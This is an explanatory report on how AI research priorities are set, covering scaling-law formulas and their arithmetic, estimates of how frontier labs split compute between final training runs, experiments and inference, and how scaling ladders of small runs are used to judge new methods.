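# How AI research priorities are chosen and what role scaling trends should play

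## What are scaling trends, and how could they set research priorities?

Scaling trends are patterns in how AI models improve as developers train them with more computing power and data. Since 2020, these patterns have influenced how AI companies, universities and funders choose what to work on. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025), a survey of 51 papers on scaling trends, reports that builders of large models rely heavily on these trends for their most important training decisions.

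Choosing what to work on is hard because computing power is scarce. While one project uses ten thousand chips for a month, no other project can use them, and nobody knows beforehand which project researchers would learn more from. A measured trend gives planners some evidence for the choice, but people disagree about how much weight it deserves. Understanding that disagreement requires a few definitions.

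### How developers build and measure a model

Compute is the amount of computation a project uses or has available. People measure it in arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations), hours of chip time or money. A language model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, usually billions of them. Training is the process of adjusting these parameters.

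Training has two main stages. In pre-training, the model receives enormous amounts of text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the training software adjusts the parameters so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that comes next. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In reinforcement learning (RL), which follows, the model attempts tasks such as solving mathematics problems or writing code, and a score for each attempt determines how the parameters change. Inference is running a finished model, for instance to answer a customer's question.

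The final training run produces the model that a company releases. Before it, the company runs many experiments, generates data, and trains models it never releases. R&D compute includes the final run and all this earlier work, and it accounts for most of AI companies' spending on compute.

Loss is the standard measure for pre-training. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, explains it as a model's surprise at each next token, averaged over a long stretch of text, so lower is better. The surprise is one bit if the model gave the true next token a probability of one half, and three bits if it gave one eighth. Many papers use natural logarithms and count in "nats" instead, and some call the same quantity log-perplexity. A loss figure depends on the text and on how the tokenizer splits it, so two labs' numbers are not directly comparable. Loss is also distinct from downstream performance,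 which is how well a model does actual tasks.

### Two formulas and their arithmetic

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained a large number of transformers, the network design behind nearly all current language models. The models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and the datasets from 22 million tokens to 23 billion. Provided that the data was plentiful and the model size suited the budget, the loss L followed a power law in the training compute C:

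L ∝ C^(−0.05)

The exponent is tiny, so loss falls slowly as compute grows. Doubling the compute multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.05), or about 0.966, a fall of 3.4%. Ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%. Halving the loss requires multiplying the compute by a factor k for which k^(−0.05) = 1/2, so k = 2^20, a little over a million.

Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) does the same calculation and calls the result "poor but predictable scaling". Each extra unit of compute yields very little by the standards of most engineering, but a planner can estimate what the next tenfold increase will achieve before funding it, which is rare in research.

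The value of reducing loss by a few percent depends on the capabilities that come with it. OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki recently published the company's internal loss figures, measured on a fixed sample of its own code. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), a digest of his post on overfeed.news, reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. So a fall of less than a quarter separates a 2022 chatbot from a system that does original mathematics. Post-training accounts for some of the difference in capability, but small percentage changes in loss clearly can accompany large ones in capability.

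Kaplan and colleagues pointed out that a pure power law must eventually fail, because it implies that loss approaches zero and no model can predict text perfectly. They calculated that their equations start to contradict one another at around 10^24 FLOP, give or take a factor of ten. By the estimate that Forethought uses, GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so the industry passed that point long ago.

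Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, built the floor into the formula. From more than 400 training runs they fitted

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the floor: the loss of an ideal predictor, which is the unpredictability of the text itself. After "My sister's name is", no amount of training makes the next word certain. A/N^a is the penalty for having a model of finite size, and it shrinks as the model grows. B/D^b is the penalty for training on a finite amount of text. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

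For Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model that the same team trained on 1.4 trillion tokens to test its results, the size penalty is 0.08 and the data penalty is 0.16, for a total loss of about 1.94. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so using ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens would take a hundred times the compute and lower the loss to about 1.81. No amount of compute could halve the loss, because the floor is 1.69. The million-fold estimate above therefore applies to the range that the 2020 experiments covered, far from the floor, and becomes an underestimate as models improve.

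Both formulas are now out of date. The 2022 paper overturned the 2020 advice on how to divide a budget between model size and data. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, then disputed the 2022 paper's fitted values and confidence intervals. The coefficients in both formulas are specific to the text, models and training methods of their time, but the general shape has lasted: smooth improvement, steeply diminishing returns and a floor.

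### Three things that go by the name of scaling

Arguments about research priorities often slide between three different meanings of "scaling".

A scaling law, in the strict sense, is a formula, like the two above, that is fitted to experiments and relates a model's loss to its size, data or compute. It is narrow and testable. Using it to predict results at a size nobody has tried is extrapolation, and Li and colleagues found no consensus on how far up one can reliably extrapolate. Only 13 of the 51 papers they surveyed trained any model above 2 billion parameters.

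People also use the word for a historical trend in capability, usually plotted against time. The research group Epoch AI merges many benchmarks into one capability index, draws a line through the best scores and extends it to get what it calls a "naive forecast". That line reflects everything that changed over the period: more compute, more data and algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in method that give the same result with less compute. (Effective compute combines physical compute with algorithmic progress. If physical compute grows fourfold in a year and methods become three times as efficient, effective compute grows twelvefold.) The slope can therefore change even if no scaling law has failed. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time labs turned to RL and reasoning models.

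The curve of loss against time also bends. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight segments to OpenAI's figures. In that fit, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Neither of the old formulas could have predicted this change, because neither includes a date or a term for better methods.

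Scaling can also be a policy, the decision to spend on more of the same. Bengio and colleagues report that the compute used for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year, and that companies have announced data-centre investments of hundreds of billions of dollars. Unlike a scaling law, a policy isn't true or false, so it has to be judged by whether it is a wise use of the money compared with the alternatives.

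The trend follows from the law only if lower loss brings better performance on tasks. Kaplan and colleagues listed this as an open question in 2020, and it has turned out to be only partly true. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix), relays figures published by Jared Kaplan, the first author of the 2020 paper and now chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, 137 against 149. The reason is RL, which comes after pre-training and so doesn't change the pre-training loss.

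Getting from the trend to the policy also requires assuming that ever-larger training runs produced the trend, which is doubtful for some recent models. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief architect Sam McCandlish, who co-led the 2020 work with Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP each to train, including some that advanced the frontier (机器之心 [Machine Heart], *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). The largest runs in the industry had probably passed that mark by 2025.

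### The levels at which someone sets priorities

Setting research priorities involves decisions of very different sizes. A company's leadership decides how much compute to buy or rent, often years ahead because data centres take that long to build. The company then has to split that compute between research and customers. Within research, someone decides which projects get chips and how many, and each researcher decides what to work on this month. Universities and funders mainly choose projects and topics, and they have far less compute to allocate.

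Scaling trends matter to each of these decisions differently. They matter a great deal when buying compute, because the buyer needs some idea of what a run ten times larger will deliver. They help little in deciding how to split compute with customers, which depends on revenue and demand. A project leader wants to know whether a method that looks good in a small test will still look good at full size. A lone researcher worries that the next larger model will make the work pointless.

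The two famous formulas describe how to divide one training run's compute between a bigger model and more text, so they don't directly answer any of these questions. Hoffmann and colleagues write that the training budget is "often known in advance", and the 2020 paper also starts from a fixed budget. By the time anyone needs to divide that budget, they have already made the decisions about priorities.

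### What the two sides disagree about

One side holds that the scaling trend is the best available guide to which research will be most productive. Part of the evidence comes from 2020, when Kaplan and colleagues found that varying a network's ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 only slightly affected the loss if the number of parameters stayed fixed. More compute, meanwhile, kept lowering the loss across many orders of magnitude. If clever design improves results by a few percent while scale keeps improving them with no visible limit, then capabilities research, the work of making models more capable, should concentrate on whatever lets training runs grow.

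Pachocki (2026) gives the current form of the underlying view in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, describing most methods in modern AI as ways of "harnessing" an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the accompanying figures as confirmation that this process can still produce improvements.

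The other side accepts that the trend may well hold but denies that it should decide what people study. This differs from believing that scaling is about to stop working. A 2024 essay in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology came closer to that belief. It called the predictability of scaling a misunderstanding and cited signs that developers were running out of good training text. The 2026 loss figures are evidence against an early stall, although they do not show how much of the fall in loss came from scale and how much from better methods.

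Forethought's version of the objection is more durable. It grants that the laws are smooth and long-lasting, but questions whether a lab should base its strategy on something that scales this badly. People reach general intelligence without reading an internet's worth of text, so learning methods with much better returns must be possible, and a curve measured on transformers contains no data about designs that nobody has scaled up. Supporters of scaling can fairly reply that, as the same essay recounts, most AI researchers before the 2020s were looking for better architectures and thought scale alone was simplistic, yet the progress came from scale.

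Setting research priorities therefore depends mainly on comparing what the next unit of compute, or the next year of a good researcher's time, would yield on a larger run with what it would yield elsewhere. The scaling trend provides an estimate only for the larger run.

A forecast is a claim about what will follow from an action, while a decision rule is a way of choosing the action, which also requires a goal and a list of alternatives. Suppose the 2022 formula were exactly right, even far outside the range of its experiments, and a developer had Chinchilla's training budget. It could train a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens and reach a loss of 1.94, or use the same compute to train one with 10 billion parameters on 9.8 trillion tokens and reach 1.95. Running a model takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so the smaller model takes about a seventh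 as much compute to run. A company with millions of customers would probably choose the smaller model, while a laboratory that wants the lower loss for its own work and will rarely run the model would choose the larger one, even though both accept the same forecast.

Now suppose a research director suspects that an untried training method could beat both. She could reserve half the compute for experiments and shrink the large model and its dataset in proportion. Using the formula, she can calculate that this would raise the loss from 1.94 to 1.96. She would need another way to estimate what the experiments might find.

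## Who decides what an AI company works on, and where does its computing power go?

Before anyone ranks the research projects at an AI company, executives decide how much compute to buy and how much of it customers will get. The research director in the last section's example kept half her compute for experiments, rather than giving the whole budget to one training run as some formulas do. At the three actual companies for which Epoch AI has made estimates, final training runs took much less than half of R&D compute spending, between about a tenth and a quarter.

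### The share that goes to final training runs

AI companies rarely publish how they divide their compute, so outsiders estimate the split from financial documents and what they know about released models. Denain and Wu (2026) did this for OpenAI and two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*.

| Company | Spending period | Models matched to it | R&D compute spending | Share on final training runs |
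|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | Released April 2024 to March 2025 | About $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | Released in 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | Released October 2024 to September 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest of the money paid for everything else in R&D compute, from experiments to synthetic data (training material that models generate).

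Each percentage is the cost of the final runs divided by total R&D compute spending, and the two numbers come from different sources. The totals for MiniMax and Z.ai are fairly reliable, because both companies disclosed them when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Z.ai's total covers only compute services bought from other firms, not its own hardware, so the true share is probably a little below 12.3%.

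OpenAI's total is less certain. Epoch AI derived it from press reports on documents that OpenAI had shared with investors in September 2024. The reports listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years" of accounts. Epoch assumed two years, which makes research spending $2 billion and the total $5 billion. If the period was three years, the total would be $6 billion and the final runs' share would drop to 8%. The figures for the last quarter of 2024 were also projections.

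For the cost of the final runs, Epoch had to make its own estimates at all three companies. Usually it starts from the number of operations in a training run:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak chip speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Peak speed is in operations per second, utilisation is the fraction of that speed the run achieves, and 3,600 converts seconds into hours. Consider a run of 10^24 FLOP on Nvidia's H800 chip, which has a peak speed of about 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second. At 25% utilisation, the run needs about 1.1 million chip-hours, which cost $2.2 million at $2 an hour. But Denain and Wu consider 15% to 35% utilisation plausible for pre-training, and prices of $1.50 to $3 an hour. Across those ranges, the same run could cost between $1.2 million and $5.6 million.

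For OpenAI's GPT-4.5, Epoch knew more about the chips than about the operations, so it estimated the cost by multiplying the number of chips by the length of the run and the hourly price. It estimated that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and lasted 90 to 165 days, basing the chip count partly on satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona. The low end of every range gives a cost of $130 million, and the high end gives $1.2 billion. The true cost is unlikely to be at either extreme, but a headline figure like 9.6% still has a wide margin of error.

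Matching models to spending periods adds more uncertainty. A company pays for a model's training months before releasing it, so Denain and Wu pair each spending period with the models released one quarter later. For instance, GPT-4.5 came out in early 2025, but Epoch thinks OpenAI trained it between about May and September 2024, so its cost belongs to 2024. The one-quarter lag is a rule of thumb, and at a company with only a few large training runs, putting one model in the wrong period could change the result substantially.

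A single uncertain model can do the same. Epoch's 90% interval for the training cost of MiniMax's video generator, Hailuo 02, runs from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls from 22.6% to 12.2%, with an interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. (That calculation is a lower bound, because it leaves the experiments behind Hailuo in the total.)

So the estimates are good evidence that final runs take a minority of R&D spending, but only weak evidence about which company spends a larger share on them. Denain and Wu tested the idea that companies behind the frontier can skip much of the exploration by copying what the leaders have learned. MiniMax fits this idea, since it spends a higher share on final runs than OpenAI does, and Anthropic says it extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. Z.ai is also behind the frontier, but its share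 is close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to show whether the idea is right.

These are all shares of spending, and shares of FLOP would be different. A rented chip costs the same whether it is calculating or idle, and chips are idle more often during experiments, because jobs fail, researchers debug their code and there are gaps between runs. Suppose a company spends 10% of its R&D compute money on final runs at 35% utilisation, and 90% on experiments at 15%. The final runs would then perform 21% of the operations. Analysts using the same data would therefore report a share about twice as large if they counted FLOP instead of dollars.

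### Research or customers

AI companies use only part of the compute they buy for R&D. According to the same investor documents, OpenAI spent about $1.8 billion on inference in 2024, so R&D took almost three quarters of its compute. In 2025 the split between R&D and inference was roughly even, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

OpenAI's research budget grew anyway. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites media reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025. Half of that is $8 billion, 60% more than the R&D figure for 2024. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. These totals presumably exclude the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers, and including them would move the split further towards inference.

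Epoch converts each company's mix of hardware into an equivalent number of H100 chips. It estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 100,000 at the end of 2023 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. By then, it estimates, Google DeepMind had 1.6 million, with an interval from 1.0 to 2.5 million, and Anthropic had 1.2 million. With a million, a company could do dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4's at the same time, which helps explain how a final run can be enormous in absolute terms and still be a small part of the R&D budget.

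Anthropic's figures are now the best documented of any frontier company because it went public in 2026. Before that, outsiders relied on the press. Epoch AI used reports in The Information to estimate that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, and called these estimates somewhat speculative. Anthropic then filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which US regulators require before a company sells shares to the public.

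Anthropic reported $8.945 billion in compute and infrastructure expense for the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*). Most of it went to R&D and less than a third to serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, puts the cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion, or 27% of the total. Customers used the smaller share of compute even though revenue had grown fourteenfold in a year, to $16.3 billion.

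*Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic's compute cost $5.6 billion in the second quarter. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) puts the third-quarter cost at nearly $10 billion, roughly 75% more. Revenue rose by 47% over the same period, and Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million.

Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on $5.0 billion of compute rented under short-term commitments, along with $2.0 billion of charges for matching employees' donations. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company's statement that such compute "currently costs significantly more" than the equivalent under multi-year contracts. About half of the quarter's compute bill came from capacity that Anthropic hadn't arranged early enough to get the lower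 price.

Compute also costs more than people do. Z.ai spent $183 million on R&D compute and $72 million on staff in the first half of 2025. MiniMax spent $142 million and $48 million, respectively, in the first three quarters of that year. Supplying an ambitious researcher with chips can therefore cost much more than employing them, which gives whoever allocates the chips more control over the research agenda than whoever does the hiring.

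### Buying compute before choosing the projects

Because data centres take a long time to build, a company commits to most of its compute well before it knows what it will run. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) follows one Anthropic plan from start to finish.

In November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year, Anthropic announced that it would invest $50 billion in American data centres. It didn't have the money, so it promised to lease more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips, called TPUs, for five years. Based on that promise, lenders committed $34.5 billion to buy the chips. Broadcom, which benefits when more of these chips go into use, agreed to cover part of the losses if Anthropic stopped paying. Other lenders provided about $15.2 billion for five data centres before construction had begun, and Google gave a similar guarantee on the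 rent.

The chips arrive in about 16 batches over a little more than a year. The first racks were going in by August 2026, nine months after the announcement, and the lenders expected to have paid out around $24 billion, or 70% of the chip money, by summer 2027. A typical chip in this plan therefore goes into use about 12 to 18 months after Anthropic decided to get it.

A plan of this kind includes a forecast of demand, since customers will have to cover much of the rent, and a forecast of returns to scale. Anthropic uses most of its compute for R&D, so it must expect that a much larger research budget in 2027 will produce models good enough to justify the cost. Nobody can know in 2025 which experiments will be worth running in 2027, so the company is relying on a general belief that more compute will keep improving its models. A smooth scaling trend is the best-known evidence for that belief.

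Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at the DealBook Summit in December 2025 that a company that buys too little computing capacity loses customers to competitors, while one that buys too much may not earn enough revenue to cover its bills. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that his rule is to plan around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of Anthropic's expectations, so that the company could still pay if demand disappointed.

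At the same event, Amodei warned that some rivals were taking far too much risk. Kim argues in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* that this caution was a mistake and that Anthropic underestimated the growth in demand. The third-quarter accounts partly support Kim's argument, because a company with plenty of capacity wouldn't rent $5 billion of it at a premium. But Anthropic paid extra during the boom because it was following a rule meant to avoid a possible bankruptcy in a slump. There hasn't been a slump, so one quarter is a poor test of that rule.

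Published totals for what Anthropic has promised to spend range from under $500 billion to over $900 billion, mostly because they count different things. The first version of the S-1, on 26 October, left the total blank (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*), so reporters added up the parts themselves. Forlini combined $417 billion of deals starting in 2026 and 2027 with $125 billion to $150 billion starting between 2028 and 2031. Kahn counted at least $475 billion of cloud purchases, and up to $750 billion including chip leases. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put the total at roughly $800 billion.

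In an amended filing on 2 November, Anthropic put its signed purchase commitments and leases at $895.4 billion, including those signed after 30 September. Nearly all of this was for compute and infrastructure. In another amended filing on 10 November, it raised the total to $900.9 billion, of which $451.6 billion falls before the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045.

The near-term figure matters most for research planning. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the 12 months from October 2026, while its third-quarter spending on compute was equivalent to about $40 billion a year. The two figures don't cover exactly the same categories, but they suggest that Anthropic has already committed to a much larger compute budget for 2027, before its researchers have proposed most of the projects that will use it.

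Some contracts leave more room to change course. SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, rents part of its computing capacity to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, according to its prospectus (quoted in Willison, 2026). Either side can end the arrangement with 90 days' notice. Anthropic could therefore leave if a better method halved the number of chips it needed, but SpaceX could also take the chips back for its own models.

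Long commitments also affect which projects get approved. Once a company owes rent on a cluster, leaving it idle saves almost nothing, so a company that assigns ten thousand chips to a project gives up only whatever else those chips could have done. That may be very little in a year when the company bought too much compute, and large training runs become easy to approve, but in a year of shortage the same project has to displace paying customers or other research. A good idea's chance of getting compute therefore depends partly on how accurately the company forecast demand a year or two earlier.

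### Who divides the compute

The board has the highest authority, and Anthropic's has an unusual composition. According to the S-1, a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company elects a majority of the directors, while a single share held by the seven founders carries 50.1% of the vote on most other matters. These arrangements determine who can replace the chief executive, but not which experiments get chips.

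At Google and Meta, the frontier lab has to share computing power with the rest of the parent company before it can divide its portion among research projects. Google says that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and Google DeepMind shares the other half with products such as recommendation systems. By outside estimates, Meta in mid-2025 used about half of its compute for frontier AI and half for the systems that choose posts and advertisements. A DeepMind researcher may therefore lose chips to a part of Google that has no interest in the research.

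OpenAI's executives have described their procedure in the most detail. In a 2025 podcast interview, Brockman said that chief executive Sam Altman and Fidji Simo, then in charge of applications, decided how to split computing power between research and products. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and head of research Mark Chen decided how to divide it within research. A small operations team then moved chips from projects winding down to projects about to start. Brockman called allocation "pain and suffering" because every team has a good case for more.

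In another podcast interview late that year, Chen said that every month or two he and Pachocki went through a spreadsheet of roughly 300 projects, tried to understand each one, and ranked them. Half an hour on each project would take 150 hours, about four weeks of full-time work, so two executives with other duties can't study most of them closely. They have to rely on short summaries of evidence, which gives a project with a clear result from a small training run an advantage over one whose value is hard to show early.

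Both men were describing their own company in public interviews that also help attract staff. Their accounts are good evidence of who had formal authority and how often they used it, but weaker evidence of how the arguments went or what happened when a product launch needed chips promised to researchers.

In a 2024 podcast interview, David Luan, who worked on large models at OpenAI and then at Google, described how Google used to divide its compute. Researchers at Google Brain, one of the two labs that later merged into Google DeepMind, each had an allowance of credits to spend on chips. Anyone who wanted to train a very large model had to persuade some twenty colleagues to give up their own work for a while. Luan thought this was an important reason why Google, which had invented the transformer, didn't build GPT-3 first.

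Jeff Dean, now Google's chief scientist, recalls writing a one-page memo arguing that Google was wasting its people and compute by splitting them among several large-model efforts. The combined effort became Gemini.

A company that ranks projects centrally, rather than giving out individual credits, favours a few big ideas over many small ones. It has therefore taken a partial position on how much scale matters, even if its leaders don't describe it that way. Luan favoured concentration and had left for a competitor's approach. Google's decentralised projects included the transformer, but his account can't show what the company gained from the small projects that the credits supported.

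Leaders can also set a direction for the whole company that a monthly ranking is unlikely to change. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that its core business plan is "closing the loop", which means using AI systems to develop better AI systems. He adds that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. The company also warned investors in the November amendment that it might "imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically faster progress caused by AI. At such a company, a proposal unrelated to automating research would presumably need a stronger case than one that helps with it.

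### Researchers who left

Jerry Tworek, a vice president of research who had led much of OpenAI's work on reasoning models, resigned in January 2026. He said publicly that he wanted to explore kinds of research that were hard to do at OpenAI.

The fuller account comes mostly from unnamed sources. The Financial Times reported in February 2026, citing ten current and former employees, that OpenAI had moved resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT. Researchers had to apply to senior executives for computing credits, and some who worked on other projects said they received too few or none. The newspaper's sources said Tworek had wanted more compute and staff for continual learning, in which a model keeps learning from new data after its training. Pachocki reportedly disagreed with his approach and thought the existing language-model design was more promising.

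Chen rejected the general claim. He told the newspaper that long-term, foundational research still received most of OpenAI's compute and investment, and included hundreds of projects that started from researchers' own ideas.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Epoch's estimates match Chen's claim that most R&D compute goes to something other than final training runs. But the complaint was about the kind of exploration that compute supports. A company can devote most of its research compute to long-term work on language models and still turn down almost every proposal that starts from a different design. If the report about Tworek is accurate, the dispute was over which research would succeed, and the person in charge of the chips made an ordinary scientific judgement that may turn out right or wrong.

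Departures are also biased evidence. People whose projects ranked highly have less reason to resign or talk to reporters, so interviews with former staff will tend to exaggerate how often good long-term work is rejected. Official statements understate it. To estimate the true rate, an outsider would need to see the list of rejected projects and wait several years to find out which of them succeeded elsewhere.

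### What the exploration prepares

Most research compute goes to exploration, meaning runs whose main product is knowledge, so a frontier company does more than train one ever-larger model. Denain and Wu point out that if most of the spending goes to finding out what works, a competitor that learns the answer could reproduce the result for a fraction of the original cost.

Much of this exploration, however, serves the next large run. Engineers use smaller trainings, called "derisking runs", to check whether a planned model will behave as expected before the company commits a whole cluster to it. If a company tries 20 variants of a method, each at a twentieth of the planned size, the trials cost as much as the final run. The accounts then show equal spending on exploration and training, although all of it went towards the same model.

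In 2024 OpenAI spent more than nine times as much on other R&D compute as on the final training runs of released models. The other spending covered trial runs for GPT-4.5, synthetic data, failed ideas, and basic research that might not matter for years. Some of this work had little to do with the next model, but Epoch's figures don't show how much. Most of the spending can be counted as either the cost of scaling well or the search for new methods, depending on which someone believes drives progress.

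## How do labs judge from small experiments which ideas deserve more compute?

A clear result from a small training run helps a proposal when executives have hundreds of projects to rank. Labs usually get such results from a scaling ladder, a series of training runs of increasing size from which they predict how a method will perform at full size. To be certain that a new method beats the current one in a final training run, a lab would have to do that run twice, once with each method, which costs too much. Several recent studies have measured how well scaling ladders work, and the results depend heavily on what the lab is choosing between and how carefully it tunes the small models.

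### Climbing the ladder

AI companies rarely publish their ladders, but Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ArchSpace*, describe one in full. ArchSpace is a public platform for testing changes to a model's architecture, meaning the kinds of layers in the network and how they connect. Its procedure resembles the ones that companies use, and goes roughly like this:

1. Train the old and new architectures on the same text, cut into tokens in the same way, and measure the loss of both on the same held-out text.
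2. Do this at five compute budgets, the rungs of the ladder, from 10^18 to 10^20 FLOP. Each rung has about three times the compute of the one below.
3. Tune both architectures at each rung. This means trying several model sizes, learning rates (how far each training step moves the parameters) and batch sizes (how much text the model processes per step), and keeping the best result.
4. Fit a curve with a floor to each architecture's best losses.
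5. Extend both curves to the target size and compare them there.
6. If the new architecture is ahead by more than the likely error, go up to a larger test. ArchSpace's is a model with 1 billion parameters, trained on about 150 billion tokens and then tested on actual tasks. Otherwise, drop the idea or look for a fault in the tuning.

The smaller runs use little compute. One run at each of the five budgets takes 1.44 × 10^20 FLOP in total, and the largest run accounts for 69% of that.

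To check the forecasts, the team fitted curves for two existing architectures, Qwen3.5 and OLMo3, and then trained four larger models with up to about ten times the compute of the top rung. Every forecast was within 0.5% of the measured loss. But between the two larger Qwen3.5 runs, 2.2 times the compute lowered the loss by only 3.3%, so an error of 0.5% is equivalent to about 12% of the compute. The forecasts were also too high for Qwen3.5 and too low for OLMo3. If the largest error for each had occurred at the same budget, a comparison between the two would have been off by 0.8%, or about a fifth of the compute. With forecasts this accurate, researchers could identify a method that halves the compute needed to reach a given loss, but not one that reduces it by 5%.

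The forecasts also got worse when the team trained models for much longer. Models of about 1 billion parameters had trained on around 10 tokens per parameter on the ladder, but they trained on 130 or more in the follow-up test. The Qwen3.5 curve overestimated the loss of every run in that test, by about 1% on average, and the learning rate the team chose was 3.6 times the predicted best. The total compute was similar to that of the largest earlier forecast, so the larger errors weren't due to more compute.

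The best-known forecast of this kind is in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. The company reports that it predicted the model's final loss on a sample of OpenAI's internal code from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It made the prediction soon after the run began, without using any of the run's own results. So a developer with one well-understood method can sometimes extrapolate from very small models to a very large one. The forecast doesn't show whether OpenAI could have chosen correctly between two methods from such small models, because it trained only one GPT-4 and had no full-size alternative to compare it with.

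### How the winner of a small test can lose at full size

Suppose a lab's current method has a loss of 1.70 + 1.50 × C^(−0.10), and a new method has a loss of 1.90 + 1.20 × C^(−0.12), where C is compute as a multiple of the smallest run. These numbers are invented, but the curves have realistic shapes.

| Compute | Loss, current method | Loss, new method | Lead of the new method |
|---|---|---|---|
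| 1 | 3.20 | 3.10 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 2.89 | 2.81 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 2.65 | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 2.45 | 2.42 | 0.03 |
| 10,000 | 2.30 | 2.30 | 0.00 |
| 100,000 | 2.17 | 2.20 | −0.03 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.08 | 2.13 | −0.05 |

A lab that trained only the smallest models would see a clear lead and adopt the new method. At a million times the compute, this would be a mistake, because the current method could reach the same loss with a little over a quarter of the compute. A lab with three rungs would get some warning, since the lead shrinks from 0.10 to 0.08 to 0.06. But the curves don't cross until a hundred times the compute of its top rung, where it has no data.

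In real experiments, the better of two options can change over a much smaller increase in scale. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) examines how many times developers should repeat their training text when they have too little of it. On text derived from Wikipedia, models with 35 million parameters reached a lower loss with 36 repetitions than with 24. At 80 million parameters, the loss was 0.139 nats lower with 24 repetitions, probably because larger models memorise repeated text sooner.

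In the invented example, the new method loses because its floor is higher, and small runs reveal very little about the floor. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted the same kind of curve to several independent samples of runs, using models of 4 to 34 million parameters. The fits agreed near the data but gave widely varying floors, so the curves diverged at larger sizes. Models this small are so far above the floor that many combinations of floor and slope fit their results about equally well.

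The same team showed how much this can matter by revisiting where transformers should put their normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers passing through the network. The original design put these layers after each block of computation (post-norm), and the field took nearly three years to settle on putting them before each block (pre-norm). Lourie and colleagues trained hundreds of models of each type at 4, 34 and 134 million parameters, using less compute than five runs of a 1-billion-parameter model.

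Pre-norm did better at the sizes the team tested. Beyond those sizes, the post-norm curve eventually crossed below the pre-norm curve if each design had its own floor, but pre-norm stayed ahead if both had the same floor. The team chose pre-norm because it led at the tested sizes and was easier to tune at every size. That seems a sensible judgement, but the extrapolated curves alone could have supported either choice. The researchers also knew the accepted answer before they began, so their choice is weaker evidence than a real forecast would be.

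### Tuning the old method as well as the new one

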